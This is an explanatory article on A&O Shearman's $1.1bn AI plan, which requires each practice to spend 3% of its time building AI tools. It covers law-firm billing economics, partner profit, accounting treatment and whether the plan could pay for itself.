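# A&amp;O Shearman's requirement that lawyers spend 3% of their time building AI tools

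## How a large law firm sells its time

On 5 November 2026 the international law firm A&O Shearman announced a five-year artificial intelligence plan, which it valued at $1.1bn. Each practice (a group of lawyers in one area of law, such as antitrust or leveraged finance) must spend at least 3% of its time building AI tools for that area. Most of the $1.1bn is the value of lawyers' time, not cash, according to Chronicle.lu's *A&O Shearman Announces €1bn AI Investment* (2026).

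A law firm sells its lawyers' hours, so it can fund a project by setting some of those hours aside. How much this costs, and who bears the cost, depends on how an hour of legal work turns into money.

### From an hour's work to a partner's profit

Large commercial law firms charge for much of their work by time. Suppose an associate, a qualified lawyer whom the firm employs but who is not a partner, spends an hour checking clauses in a loan agreement for a bank. All figures in this example are invented round numbers.

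She first enters the hour in a timesheet, typically in units of six minutes, under a code for the bank's matter and with a line describing the work. It is now a billable hour, meaning an hour of work that a lawyer records for a client matter and that the firm charges at the lawyer's rate. Her rate is $1,000. At the end of the month, the partner who looks after the bank reads the draft bill, decides that the checking took too long, and takes off $100. The bank's own lawyers query the rest and settle for $50 less. The firm collects $850, which is 85% of the value of the hour at her full rate. Lawyers call this percentage the firm's realisation.

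Out of that $850 the firm has to cover the associate's salary, the support staff, the rent, the insurance and the software. Put those costs at $500 for each billable hour. The remaining $350 is profit, and it goes to the equity partners, the lawyers who co-own the firm and share what it earns. (Many firms also have partners who hold the title but draw a salary or a fixed sum.)

Suppose the firm's 600 lawyers, 100 of them equity partners, together record a million billable hours a year on the same terms. The firm collects $850m and spends $500m, leaving a profit of $350m. Dividing that by the 100 equity partners gives a profit per equity partner, or PEP, of $3.5m. PEP rises when profit grows or when fewer equity partners share the same profit. It is an average, and a firm may pay its most valued partners several times what it pays others.

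Most of the million hours come from lawyers who own no part of the firm, so the firm needs a way to make sure they record enough hours. Firms usually set an hours target, which is the number of billable hours they expect from each lawyer in a year, say 1,600. They often tie bonuses to the target, and an associate who falls well short of it two years running may also start to worry about keeping their job.

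Some clients prefer a fixed fee, a sum agreed for a piece of work however long it takes. For example, the bank might agree to pay $50,000 for a review of all its loan agreements, which the firm expects to take 50 hours at $1,000 an hour. If the review takes 80 hours, the firm earns $625 an hour. If new software cuts the work to 25 hours, the firm earns $2,000 an hour. Under hourly billing, the same software would reduce the bank's bill to $25,000 unless the firm raised its rates. At the same rates, the firm would need to find other paying work for the 25 hours saved to make up the lost revenue. This is why arguments about AI in law firms tend to become arguments about pricing.

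### Hours that no client pays for

If the associate had spent her hour testing a contract-review tool, the firm would still have paid her salary and its rent. The equity partners would therefore have lost the whole $850 fee, not just the $350 of profit. This assumes that the bank's work was waiting and that nobody else picked it up. In a quiet month, the firm might not have sold the hour to anyone, and the testing would then have cost the partners almost nothing. Anyone pricing lawyers' time has to judge which case is more common.

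The associate has her own reasons to prefer working for the bank. Fifty hours on the tool leave her 50 hours short of her target, unless the firm gives her hours credit, which means counting work that no client pays for toward the target. Her practice head, who is responsible for the practice's fees, would probably also prefer that she work on the loan agreements. Harris-Davison (2026) reported the November announcement in *A&O Shearman lawyers ordered to sacrifice billable hours to build AI tools*. The word "sacrifice" in the title reflects how firms run on timesheets ordinarily describe time that isn't billed.

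The way law firms are owned makes the problem worse. A tool pays off over years, if it pays off at all, while a partnership typically shares out its profit every year. A listed company that spends heavily on development can hope that its share price will reflect the future earnings, and shareholders who don't want to wait can sell. Equity partners in a big law firm generally have no such shares to sell. When they retire, they take out the capital they put in, and the colleagues who stay benefit from whatever the firm has built. A partner three years from retirement who votes for a five-year project is therefore giving up profit for the benefit of the remaining partners.

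Firms make exceptions, and the best established is pro bono work, which lawyers do free of charge for charities and people who cannot pay. Many large firms, especially American ones, count it toward the hours target, either in full or up to a cap. Firms also require training, as professional regulators often do, but associates commonly record it under an internal code and get little or no credit for it. The same is true of writing briefings for clients or helping a partner pitch for work. Firms expect lawyers to fit these tasks around their billable work, so lawyers do them largely in the evenings.

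A&O Shearman's lawyers did almost 120,000 hours of pro bono work in the year to 30 April 2025, the firm reported with that year's results (A&O Shearman, 2025). That is an average of about 30 hours for each of its nearly 4,000 lawyers, or just under four working days. The firm did not say in those results how the hours counted for the lawyers who worked them.

### The firm and its partners

A&O Shearman was formed on 1 May 2024 by the merger of Allen & Overy and Shearman & Sterling, according to its *Financial results for legacy Allen & Overy* (2024). Allen & Overy belonged to the "magic circle", the small group of leading London firms. Shearman & Sterling was a much smaller New York firm. Bloomberg Government's *A&O Partners Earned £2.2 Million Year Ahead of Shearman Merger* called the merged firm the world's fourth-largest, with an estimated $3.5bn in annual revenue, and said the merger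 appealed to Allen & Overy because it offered a foothold in the American deals market. A&O Shearman's careers site at the time listed nearly 4,000 lawyers, including 800 partners, in 48 offices across 29 countries.

In September 2024, soon after the merger, the firm decided to cut its partners by 10%, close its Johannesburg office and shut its consulting business, according to Bloomberg Government's *A&O Shearman to Cut 10% of Partners, Close South Africa Post* (2024). With 800 partners, that meant cutting 80. Legal Business' *A&O Shearman's hard reset* reports that 130 partners, or around one in six, have left since the merger took effect. Not all of these departures were the firm's choice. Global Legal Post's *A&O Shearman posts flat revenue as PEP returns to pre-merger levels* (2026) describes respected veterans and practice heads leaving for rivals, including Paul Weiss, Latham & Watkins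 and Sullivan & Cromwell.

The firm's financial results still recovered. The figures below come from its published annual results, the latest of which is A&O Shearman (2026).

| Year to 30 April | Firm | Revenue | Profit before tax | PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Allen & Overy alone | $2.7bn (£2.2bn) | $1.3bn (£1.0bn) | $2.7m (£2.2m) |
| 2025 | A&O Shearman | $3.7bn (£2.9bn) | $1.4bn (£1.1bn) | $2.6m (£2.0m) |
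| 2026 | A&O Shearman | $3.7bn (£2.8bn) | $1.6bn (£1.2bn) | $2.9m (£2.2m) |

Revenue stood still in dollars in the latest year and slipped in sterling, yet profit rose by 14%. The gain must have come from lower costs, which fell from roughly $2.3bn to $2.1bn. Profit now makes up 43% of revenue, a ratio that the Law Gazette (2026) thought would encourage people who want a levy on City firms to fund legal aid. (For the invented associate's hour it was 41%.)

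In sterling, profit per equity partner (PEP) has returned to its level in Allen & Overy's last year as a separate firm. The comparison is slightly unfair to the merged firm, because Allen & Overy's profit that year included proceeds from a deal in which private equity investors bought into aosphere, its legal technology unit. A&O Shearman maintained that, on a like-for-like basis, even its 2025 PEP of $2.6m was higher than either of the two old firms' figures the year before.

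The number of partners who share the profit is harder to establish because the firm published no headcount with its 2026 results. Legal Cheek's *A&O Shearman partners see pay climb to £2.2 million as revenue stalls* (2026) put the partnership at about 710, down from around 740 a year earlier, and described it as a full equity partnership, in which every partner is an owner. Endole's company-data listing, *Allen Overy Shearman Sterling LLP*, showed a similar 734 officers in October 2025. But $1.6bn divided among 710 partners is about $2.25m each, while the firm reports profit per equity partner (PEP) of $2.9m. Dividing the profit by the reported PEP gives about 550 equity partners. Because both published figures are rounded, the result could be anywhere between about 525 and 580, still well below 710.

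The growth rates also show that the firm uses two different partner counts. Revenue per partner rose 11.3% in a year when revenue was flat, so the number of partners in that calculation must have fallen by about a tenth. Profit rose 14% and PEP 12%, so the number of equity partners in the PEP calculation must have grown by one or two per cent. The firm has not explained the difference. It may leave some 150 partners on fixed pay out of PEP, or it may count several partners with small shares as one partner with a full share. The better figure is 550 for calculations about profit and 710 for counting people with the title of partner.

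Legal Cheek attributed the rise in PEP largely to the smaller partnership. By the firm's own percentages, PEP did not rise because fewer owners were dividing the same profit, as that explanation suggests. If the departures did help, they did so by reducing costs, which would happen if the firm had been treating the pay of the partners who left as an expense.

The latest available count of all the firm's lawyers dates from the merger. The profile beside *We're Delivering On Our Ambition* (2025), a December release from A&O Shearman, still lists "nearly 4,000 lawyers". The partnership has lost about 90 people since the merger, and the number of associates may have risen or fallen, so 4,000 is best treated as a rough ceiling. That gives about seven lawyers per equity partner, including the partner, and revenue of about $925,000 per lawyer.

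American rivals do far better on both measures. In the 2026 ranking of the hundred largest US firms, Kirkland & Ellis has $2.5m of revenue per lawyer and $11.1m of PEP, while PEP is $9.8m at Davis Polk and $12.2m at Wachtell (Above the Law, 2026). Above the Law, a legal news site, introduced PEP as the number that "every equity partner actually cares about". A partner whose clients would follow them to another firm can compare $2.9m with what a competitor offers, and could leave if asked to give up fees this year for tools that may earn something later.

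## What the firm has said about organising the 3%

A&O Shearman's partners agreed to the AI plan in autumn 2026, committing more than 5% of the firm's annual revenue for five years, as Harris-Davison reported. Most of this is time lawyers will spend building tools under the 3% requirement. The requirement applies to each practice as a whole, so an antitrust practice could meet it even if half its lawyers never worked on a tool.

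The firm justifies the rule by its own experience. In four years of trying different approaches, it found that AI made the most difference when legal teams "embed deep product expertise into AI systems" that can then be used across a whole area of law. Chronicle.lu gives the same reasoning, saying that specialist tools containing legal expertise had been more valuable to clients than generic ones. If that is right, developers can't build the tools alone, because the expertise belongs to lawyers who are busy with clients. An earlier article on the firm's website, *AI leadership practicing what we preach*, likewise attributed the quality of the firm's existing products to the "significant amount of lawyer time" spent on them.

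A lawyer-built tool is software whose legal content, instructions and tests come from practising lawyers, usually working with developers. Suppose a leveraged finance practice, which advises on loans to heavily indebted companies, wants a tool that flags unusual terms in draft loan agreements. A lawyer lists the terms worth checking and writes down what is normal for each. She drafts instructions for the AI model and runs it on 50 old agreements that her colleagues have already reviewed. She marks what the model missed and any false alarms, and works through the errors with a developer. When lenders start accepting different terms the following year, someone has to update the list of normal terms.

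### Three people, or an hour a week from everyone

According to press reports of the plan, practice heads can assign a few people to the work full time or spread it across the practice, and the firm tracks the hours.

In a practice of 100 lawyers who each work an assumed 1,800 hours a year, 3% comes to 5,400 hours of building, equal to the full working year of three lawyers. Spread evenly, that is 54 hours each, or a little over an hour a week. If the firm has 4,000 lawyers, the total is 216,000 hours a year, nearly twice the time its lawyers recently gave to pro bono work.

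Three full-time builders would get enough practice to become good at writing instructions for a model, testing the results, and explaining to a developer why an answer that looks right is wrong. They could also spend a whole week on a difficult problem, and everyone would know whom to call when the tool broke. But they would stop doing the work that the tool is for. After a year away from live deals, they might not know which terms lenders had begun to accept, and an associate among them would have a year less deal experience when the firm next chose partners. The practice head would also be tempted to send whoever was easiest to spare.

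An hour a week from everyone would keep the tool closer to current work. A lawyer who met a new clause on Tuesday could add it on Friday, and a hundred people would notice more mistakes than three would. But lawyers would spend much of each hour remembering where they had stopped, and the hour would be the first thing they dropped when a deal was closing. Lawyers who had each contributed a little might also feel that the tool was someone else's responsibility.

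A mixture of the two arrangements looks more sensible than either alone, and the reported choice doesn't seem to rule it out. Two full-time builders would supply 3,600 of the 5,400 hours. The other 98 lawyers would each have to contribute about 18 hours, or 25 minutes a week, which is enough for testing and answering the builders' questions.

Small practices have less choice. A practice of 20 lawyers must spend 1,080 hours a year on building, or 60% of one person's time. If its head assigned one lawyer full time, the practice would be spending 5% of its time on building, rather than the required 3%. It could assign someone for three days a week, but law firms find it hard to stop urgent client work from cutting into part-time arrangements.

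### "Time" or "billable hours"

Reports of the announcement differ on what the 3% is a percentage of. Chronicle.lu reported that each practice would dedicate at least 3% of its "time", and Peacock (2026), in *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years*, also wrote "time". Harris-Davison wrote "billable hours". LawFuel's *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) gave the rule as 3% of time, then treated it as 3% of fee-earning time.

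The number of hours depends on whether the 3% applies to billable hours or to all working time. If an associate works 2,300 hours a year, of which 1,800 are billable and 500 go on training, pitches, briefings and administration, 3% of her billable hours is 54 hours and 3% of all her time is 69. For a practice of 100 such lawyers, the difference is 1,500 hours a year, which is most of one full-time lawyer's working hours.

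The effect of the requirement depends on which work the tool-building replaces. If the 3% comes out of billable hours, clients get less of the practice's time and the partners forgo fees. If it can come out of all working time, a practice head could meet the requirement without losing fees by cancelling some training and asking for fewer client briefings. The head could also add the tool-building to everyone's existing workload.

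Whether the hours count towards an associate's target is a separate matter, because a practice can plan to take 54 hours from client work and still leave her target at 1,800 billable hours. The table compares four versions of the rule for this associate, assuming she always meets her target.

| Version of the rule | Building | Client work | Other work | Total hours | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
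| 3% of billable hours, with credit | 54 | 1,746 | 500 | 2,300 | Partners, in fees |
| 3% of billable hours, no credit | 54 | 1,800 | 500 | 2,354 | The associate, in free time |
| 3% of all time, with credit | 69 | 1,731 | 500 | 2,300 | Partners, in fees |
| 3% of all time, no credit, other work cut | 69 | 1,800 | 431 | 2,300 | Training, pitches and briefings |

If lawyers get credit for the time they spend building tools, the partners pay for it under either wording. Otherwise the partners may pay nothing, at least in the first year, and "sacrifice billable hours" would be misleading. An associate deciding whether to volunteer would do better to ask about credit than about the 3%.

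Chronicle.lu's account of the terms does not mention credit towards associates' targets, and five days after the announcement LawFuel still treated the effect on those targets as an open question. The firm has reportedly chosen full-time assignments, and an associate who builds tools all year would record no client hours. No practice head could reasonably ask this of her without giving credit or waiving her target, so the firm presumably has some such arrangement for full-time builders. It may not do the same for a colleague who builds for about an hour a week, whose 54 hours a year would be much easier to overlook.

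"Time" is probably the firm's own word, since Chronicle.lu's report follows the announcement closely and two other outlets used the same term. The firm may still mean something close to 3% of billable hours. It valued the plan at $1.1bn, which would be hard to reach unless it priced most of the hours at roughly what clients pay.

### AI in bonuses and reviews

A&O Shearman's lawyers already had a personal reason to take part, because the firm has reportedly counted AI use in bonuses and performance reviews since summer 2026. It weighs reusable prompts (written instructions to an AI model) and precedents (templates that lawyers adapt for each new client) separately from a lawyer's personal productivity.

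The separation makes sense, because someone who builds a tool for others can look unproductive. An associate might spend ten hours writing and testing a prompt that extracts the termination rights from supply contracts. If it saves her one hour on her own matter, she has lost nine hours of her own time. But if a hundred colleagues then save an hour each, the firm has saved about 90 hours overall. If her review counted only her own output, she would be discouraged from doing it again.

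Nearly everyone at the firm uses its AI tools, so reviewers can no longer learn much from whether a lawyer uses them. A firm that wants to tell people apart has to look at how much they use the tools or what comes of it. In September 2026, 96% of partners and 93% of lawyers used them, according to Chronicle.lu. They completed more than 558,000 activities on Harvey, which comes from a legal AI company of the same name, and ContractMatrix, a contract tool the firm built with Harvey and Microsoft. With about 4,000 lawyers, that is roughly 150 activities for each lawyer who used the tools, or seven per working day. Chronicle.lu does not define an activity, which might be a one-line question or a review of a 200-page contract.

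Lawyers can game a count of how much they use or build AI tools. They have worked to hours targets throughout their careers and know how to meet them. If activities count, some people will ask the software questions whose answers they already know. If reusable prompts count, the firm's library may fill with near-identical prompts for summarising a lease. The 3% requirement has the same weakness, since a practice can record idle time as time spent building. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

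David Wakeling, the firm's global head of AI, says the aim is to redesign the service itself, which goes well beyond getting lawyers to use software more. He told Harris-Davison that the firm designs each AI solution with the client and wants earlier conversations about how "the work, the relationship and the economics" can change. In its statement, the firm promised a "step change" in how it designs and delivers legal work and trains its people.

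That is a reasonable account of what the measures are for, but it doesn't answer the objection. A lawyer up for a bonus in the spring responds to what her reviewer counts, whatever the head of AI hopes to achieve over five years. Redesigned work would show up as smaller teams on a matter, prices agreed in advance, or clients buying a new service, none of which would be measured by an hours total or a count of prompts. Counting how many colleagues still use a prompt six months later would be harder to fake, though it would favour big practices because they have more colleagues to use it.

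The bonus scheme also can't fully replace hours credit. At firms where lawyers must reach an hours target to qualify for any bonus, a lawyer who fell 50 hours short because she was writing a prompt would get none, even if the firm praised her work.

### Who answers for the tools

According to Chronicle.lu, internal governance committees oversee AI deployment across the firm's offices and practices. Qualified lawyers remain responsible for all legal advice, however much of the work AI does.

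These controls apply at different stages. A committee can stop a practice from releasing a tool that nobody has tested properly, but it can't check each answer the tool gives afterwards, so the lawyer on the matter must do that. If the loan-agreement tool misses a clause that lets a borrower move assets out of the lenders' reach, the lawyer who signed the advice is responsible, even if colleagues in another office built the tool.

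The firm had applied much the same principle to ContractMatrix. *How A&O Shearman is reshaping law with trailblazing AI tool*, an undated Microsoft article that predates the 3% plan, describes the firm's governance principles, which included managing risk from the start of the design and always involving an expert who bears final responsibility. In the article, Wakeling described the lawyer as "augmented, not displaced".

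That is easier to apply to one flagship product than to the output of every practice. The Markets Innovation Group (MIG), a practice of lawyers, developers and technologists, built ContractMatrix Vantage, which analyses large collections of documents. A specialist team like that can make testing a habit. Under the new plan, an employment lawyer with an hour a week may write instructions that colleagues in several countries rely on, and the committees will have many more tools to review.

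Individual responsibility also limits how much time the tool saves, because a lawyer who must answer for every line has good reason to reread every line. She can safely skip more of that rereading if the builders tested the tool well and told her where it fails.

Another difficulty is that the best test material for the loan-agreement tool, the practice's own past work, contains clients' confidential information. Designing a tool together with a client, as Wakeling describes, lets the firm agree with that client what it may use, but doesn't settle whether the next client, perhaps a competitor of the first, may benefit from what the tool's builders learned.

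It is even less clear whether the firm's assurance applies when clients license ContractMatrix and run it themselves, with no A&O Shearman lawyer involved. The assurance covers legal advice, and whether the software's output counts as advice probably depends on the contract and on the law of the country concerned.

### What the terms leave open

Chronicle.lu's summary of the terms does not define "building". Writing the instructions for a new tool must count, and an afternoon's training in how to use Harvey presumably does not. It is less clear whether lawyers are building when they update a precedent so that software can read it, correct a tool that has started to give wrong answers, or attend a meeting about what to build next. The Luxembourg office already has tools such as FundsFlow DocMaker, and its lawyers will want to know whether maintaining them counts toward the 3% or only creating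 new ones does.

Paid design work, where a client pays the firm to develop a tool with it, is the most awkward case because the lawyers' hours are billable and also produce an AI tool. If a practice could count those hours toward the 3%, it might meet the requirement without giving up any fees. This would suit the firm's wish to design with clients, but the plan would then cost the partners less than the headline suggests.

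The summary also doesn't distinguish between senior and junior lawyers' hours. A practice could take its 5,400 hours from trainees and first-year associates, whose time costs the least and who know the least about the area of law. The tool would then lack the deep expertise that the firm gives as the reason for the plan. Twenty hours from a senior partner might improve the tool more than 200 from a trainee, but they would add a tenth as much to the total.

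The hours also need to be checked. The firm tracks them, presumably through the timesheets where lawyers already record unbilled work, but lawyers enter the hours themselves and the practice head has an incentive to accept them. Chronicle.lu describes committees that oversee deployment but does not mention them auditing time. An outside check would have to compare the hours logged with the tools built. Otherwise, a practice that logged 5,400 hours and built nothing anyone uses would look as successful as one that built useful tools.

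The terms do not include a penalty for a practice that falls short. The busiest practices are the most likely to miss the target, since an hour away from clients costs them the most in fees. The firm could cut the practice head's share of the profit, make the practice catch up on the hours the following year, or let it buy the time from a quieter practice, though buying time would defeat the purpose of having each area's own experts build the tools. It could also do nothing, and a practice head who brings in record fees but manages only 1% is in a strong position to argue for that, especially with rival firms offering partners more money.

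## What the time is worth and what it costs the partners

A&O Shearman has published a total of $1.1bn for its AI plan but no breakdown. Peacock and Chronicle.lu report that most of it is lawyers' time. The firm's accounts allow a rough check of that claim and an estimate of what the partners are giving up.

### Rebuilding the $1.1bn

The simplest estimate takes 3% of the firm's annual revenue of $3.7bn, which is $111m a year, or $555m over five years. It assumes that all revenue comes from lawyers' time, that the hours spent building would have earned the average fee, and that revenue stays flat. LawFuel published almost the same estimate and thought it largely explained how most of the $1.1bn headline figure could be time. But $555m is only about half of that figure. Because the firm rounds both its revenue and the $1.1bn total, the exact share could be anywhere from 48% to 54%.

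If revenue grew by 5% a year after the first year, 3% of it would come to about $613m over the five years, or 56% of the total. Some of that growth would probably come from higher hourly rates, which would raise the plan's value without lawyers spending more time on tools.

The partners' reported commitment of more than 5% of annual revenue gives another check. If revenue stays flat, $1.1bn over five years is about 5.9% of revenue. If the firm values the minimum 3% of lawyers' time at its average fees, that time accounts for about half of the money. Revenue would have to grow by nearly 9% a year for the commitment to fall to 5% of revenue, and the time would then account for three-fifths.

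The estimate is slightly high because it assumes that all revenue comes from lawyers' hours. Allen & Overy's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2023* (2023) counted online subscriptions and client placements as revenue alongside legal services. Excluding such income could push the share below half if revenue is flat.

That leaves about $545m, or $109m a year. How it would be spent can only be inferred, but the obvious candidates are software licences, computing power and engineers' pay. Some could also cover more of lawyers' time, because 3% is a minimum. If practices averaged 4%, their time would be worth $740m, leaving only $360m for everything else. The total may also include spending the firm had already planned, such as existing software contracts. LawFuel points out that the firm has not said how much of the sum is cash, which makes it hard to compare with Kirkland & Ellis's $500m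 plan.

### What an hour is worth

All these figures are based on the fee the firm collects for an hour. The invented associate in the first section had a rate of $1,000 an hour, brought in $850 and cost the firm $500. A&O Shearman could have used any of these three amounts to value the time.

Valuing the time at cost gives a much smaller sum. The firm's costs are about $2.1bn a year, and 3% of that is $63m, or $315m over five years. Staff costs alone were £1.08bn, or roughly $1.4bn, in the year to April 2025, according to Legal Business' *A&O Shearman's first post-merger accounts reveal scale of pension deficit*. Three per cent of that is about $41m a year, which is still too high for lawyers alone because it includes the pay of secretaries, accountants and other support staff.

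The table compares these values at flat revenue. The full-rate rows use the earlier example's assumption that the firm collects 85% of the value of its hours at full rates. The rows for all working time use the previous section's ratio of 69 to 54 building hours.

| How the hours are valued | One year | Five years | Share of $1.1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | $41m | $207m | 19% |
| All the firm's costs | $63m | $315m | 29% |
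| Fees collected, 3% of billable hours | $111m | $555m | 50% |
| Full rates, 3% of billable hours | $131m | $653m | 59% |
| Fees collected, 3% of all working time | $142m | $709m | 64% |
| Full rates, 3% of all working time | $167m | $834m | 76% |

If most of the $1.1bn is time, the firm can't have valued the minimum hours at cost. At cost, practices would have to spend more than 5% of their time on building to reach $550m, half the total. They are free to exceed the 3% minimum, but a firm that expected 5% would have little reason to advertise 3%. It more likely valued the hours at close to the rates clients pay.

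That may not be an exaggeration, because the cost figure leaves out the partners. Allen & Overy calculated its pre-tax profit before deducting partners' pay. If the merged firm does the same, its $2.1bn of costs includes nothing for the time a senior partner spends correcting a tool. Treating the $1.6bn of profit as the partners' pay and adding it to the costs gives $3.7bn, the same as revenue, and 3% of that is again $111m.

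At the 216,000 building hours a year estimated earlier, $111m is about $514 an hour. For those hours to account for the entire $1.1bn, they would have to be priced at about $1,020 each. Some of the firm's lawyers no doubt charge that much or more, but its average fee can't be near that level unless lawyers record far fewer than the assumed 1,800 billable hours a year.

### Busy hours and idle hours

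The partners' loss depends on what the lawyers would otherwise have done with the time. Economists call this loss opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. LawFuel described 3% of fee-earning time as "real revenue forgone", but that is true only of hours the firm could have sold.

Even when a client is waiting, the firm may not lose the fee. If a bank needs an associate who is spending Friday afternoon testing the loan-agreement tool, the bank may be willing to wait until Monday. But if nobody else has time and the bank takes the work to another firm, A&O Shearman may lose more than one afternoon's fees, because the bank may use that firm for its next loan too.

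Across the firm, the cost is therefore $111m multiplied by the share of building hours that displace paid work. That is about $56m a year if half of the hours do, and about $28m if a quarter do. A&O Shearman doesn't publish how busy its lawyers are. Its reported rise in revenue per partner suggests that the remaining partners aren't short of work, but associates in some practices or countries could still have too little to do.

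A practice head has some control over how much the building time costs in fees. Deal work comes in bursts, so a practice that builds mainly in quiet weeks will give up fewer fees than one that sets aside every Friday afternoon. But a tool may need work during a busy week, and a very good year may have no quiet weeks.

The firm could also limit the loss by hiring. Across its 4,000 lawyers, the 3% requirement takes up time equal to the full-time work of about 120. If clients had enough work to fill that time, the firm could recruit 120 replacements. At its present average cost per lawyer, including rent and support, they would cost about $63m a year and preserve $111m in fees. The loss should therefore shrink after the first year or two, provided the firm can find suitable people, which will be easier for junior associates than for senior partners whom clients ask for by name.

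### What would show up in the accounts

Companies often record the cost of building software as an asset and charge it against profit over several years. A&O Shearman could in principle do the same for some of its tools, but most of the $1.1bn would probably never appear in its accounts as an asset.

Allen & Overy used international accounting standards, and its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2023* sets out the conditions for counting software spending as an asset. The firm had to show that it could technically finish the software, intended to do so and could then use or sell it. It also had to show how the software would bring in money or other economic benefits, have the resources to complete it, and be able to measure the spending reliably. It charged all other software spending, including maintenance, against profit immediately and could not later count it as an asset.

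Only some of the work on the leveraged finance tool would meet these conditions. In the first months, a lawyer tries out instructions to see whether a model can recognise unusual terms, and the practice doesn't yet know whether it will have a product. Those hours are an ordinary expense and remain one even if the tool later succeeds. Once the practice has approved a design and a budget, the hours spent on design and testing could meet the conditions, and the firm's time tracking would help measure them. Updating the list of normal terms each year would be maintenance, which is also an expense.

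Even the hours that qualify would be recorded in the accounts at what they cost the firm. An associate's hour would be recorded as a share of her pay, regardless of what a client would have been charged for it. A partner's hour would probably be recorded as zero if the partner is paid only from profits, because the firm has spent no money on it. The accounts would not show the fees the firm missed out on.

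If a quarter of the $41m of pay qualified each year, the firm would add about $10m a year to its assets. If it spread each year's cost over five years, it would charge $2m against the first year's profit, and reported profit that year would be about $8m (half a per cent) higher than if it had expensed everything. Over five years it would have recorded roughly $50m of investment in a plan that it values at $1.1bn.

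Allen & Overy's record suggests that even this may be too much. The firm began rolling out Harvey in 2022, but it did not treat any time its lawyers spent on AI in the years to April 2022 and April 2023 as an asset. In both years, it added nothing to the £51.0m its own software had originally cost. By April 2023, it had written that software down to £10.9m and had no new products under development on its balance sheet.

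Cash spending would be easier to see in the accounts than lawyers' time. If the other $109m a year were new spending on outside suppliers, it would add about £83m to the firm's overheads. Legal Business put these "other" operating costs at £446.4m in the merged firm's first accounts, so they would rise by nearly a fifth. Engineers' pay would stand out less because it would go into staff costs. The accounts for the year to April 2028 will be the first to cover a full financial year of the plan. If they show no such rise, either the other $109m is mostly more lawyers' time or the firm was already spending the money.

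### The effect on partners' profit

If the firm would otherwise have billed and collected payment for every building hour, the 3% requirement costs the partners $111m a year. All of it would come out of profit, and it equals about 7% of last year's $1.6bn. Split among the roughly 550 equity partners implied by the published figures, that is about $0.2m each, which would reduce profit per equity partner (PEP) from $2.9m to $2.7m. Split among the 710 partners that Legal Cheek reported, it is about $156,000 each.

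This figure is an upper bound for the minimum 3% of billable hours, and the real loss will probably be well below it. Some of the hours would have gone unsold, colleagues will pick up some of the work, and some lawyers will work longer. The firm also had lawyers building tools before November 2026, and the hours they would have spent on tools anyway cost the partners nothing extra. If half of the building hours displace paid work, each equity partner loses about $100,000 a year before tax. Partners generally pay tax on their share of profit personally, so a partner who pays nearly half of each extra pound in tax would be about $50,000 worse off.

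The whole plan could still cost each equity partner more than $0.2m. Practices may exceed 3%, or take 3% of all their working time out of client work, which would raise the worst case to $142m a year. If the other $109m is new cash, the partners lose it whether or not their lawyers are busy. With the $111m of lost fees, the total would be $220m a year, which is 14% of profit or $0.4m per equity partner. PEP would fall to about $2.5m, lower than in the merged firm's first year.

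None of these estimates includes anything the tools might earn.

### When the plan might pay for itself

The tools could earn money in three ways, each with a different profit margin. They could bring in new work, but lawyers would still have to do it, so only part of the fee would be profit. Licence income, which ContractMatrix already brings in, costs less to earn, though clients expect support and updates. Faster work on fixed fees raises the firm's margin only if it can sell the hours saved or employ fewer people. Anyone who prices the building hours as if lawyers would otherwise be idle can't also assume that the firm will sell every hour the tools save.

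This example uses invented figures scaled to the firm. Half of the building hours displace paid work, which costs the firm $56m a year, and it spends another $24m on engineers and software, for a total of $80m. The tools bring in nothing in the first year, and their income then rises in equal steps to its full level in year five. By then they bring in $100m a year in new fees at a 40% margin, or $40m of profit. They also save 80,000 hours on fixed-fee work, which the firm resells at $500 an hour for another $40m. Licences bring in $30m and cost $10m to support, adding $20m. After year five the firm stops building and spends $30m a year on upkeep.

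| Year | Cost | Gain | Result for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80m | $0m | –$80m | –$80m |
| 2 | $80m | $25m | –$55m | –$135m |
| 3 | $80m | $50m | –$30m | –$165m |
| 4 | $80m | $75m | –$5m | –$170m |
| 5 | $80m | $100m | $20m | –$150m |
| 6 | $30m | $100m | $70m | –$80m |
| 7 | $30m | $100m | $70m | –$10m |
| 8 | $30m | $100m | $70m | $60m |

The partners get their money back early in year eight. If they would expect the money to earn 10% a year elsewhere, the plan doesn't break even until late in year nine.

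The result depends heavily on the fixed-fee income. If rival firms build similar tools and clients negotiate fixed fees down until the extra margin is gone, the gain at full strength falls to $60m a year and the partners don't break even until year 14. Few people would expect software designed in 2027 to be earning the same income in 2040, so in that case the plan would probably never pay for itself.

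That calculation leaves out the work the firm might have lost without the tools. If clients would have moved their work to firms that had such tools, keeping it is also a gain, possibly the largest one. It is also the hardest to measure, because the firm would see only steady revenue and could not tell how much would have gone elsewhere.

A sale can bring the money in much sooner. Allen & Overy sold its aosphere unit to the investment firms Inflexion and Endicott Capital in October 2023, and the sale explains part of that year's rise in profit, according to Bloomberg Law. Profit per equity partner rose from £1.82m to £2.2m. Profit before tax rose by £153.7m while client revenue rose by only £70m, according to A&O Shearman, so at least £84m of the increase came from something other than extra fees. The sale is the most likely source of much of it. If the whole £84m came from the sale, each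 equity partner gained nearly £0.2m. The gain all went into one year's profits, so a partner who had helped pay for the unit but retired in 2022 would probably have missed it.

### Which partners pay and which gain

In the example, the partners as a group first have a net gain in year eight, but many of today's partners will have left by then. With 550 equal shares, a partner who retires at the end of year three has lost $300,000 and gets none of it back. A partner who stays for ten years gains about $360,000. An associate who becomes a partner at the start of year six gives up no profit and is about $640,000 better off by the end of year ten, though she may have spent some evenings building the tools.

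The firm's profit-sharing system probably shifts more of the cost to older partners. Goodwin's *Another Big Law Pay Structure Move As A&O Shearman Bucks A Trend* describes it as a three-tier "modified lockstep". Under a pure lockstep, a partner's share of the profit rises with years of service, and a modified one usually takes account of performance too. Long-serving partners would tend to hold the biggest shares during the years of losses, and some would retire before the gains arrived. Younger partners would hold small shares during the losses and, if they were promoted through the tiers, larger ones by the time of the gains.

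Retiring partners can't make up the difference when they withdraw their capital, which at Allen & Overy was proportional to their profit-sharing points. Some may have kept a small interest in later profits, because Allen & Overy also set aside money for early retirements, in amounts based on its forecasts of future profit.

Legal Business reported that the total capital partners had put into the firm also more than doubled, to £421.3m, in the merged firm's first year, partly because the merger brought in more partners and made all of them owners. Partners who have just paid in more capital may be less willing to give up income as well.

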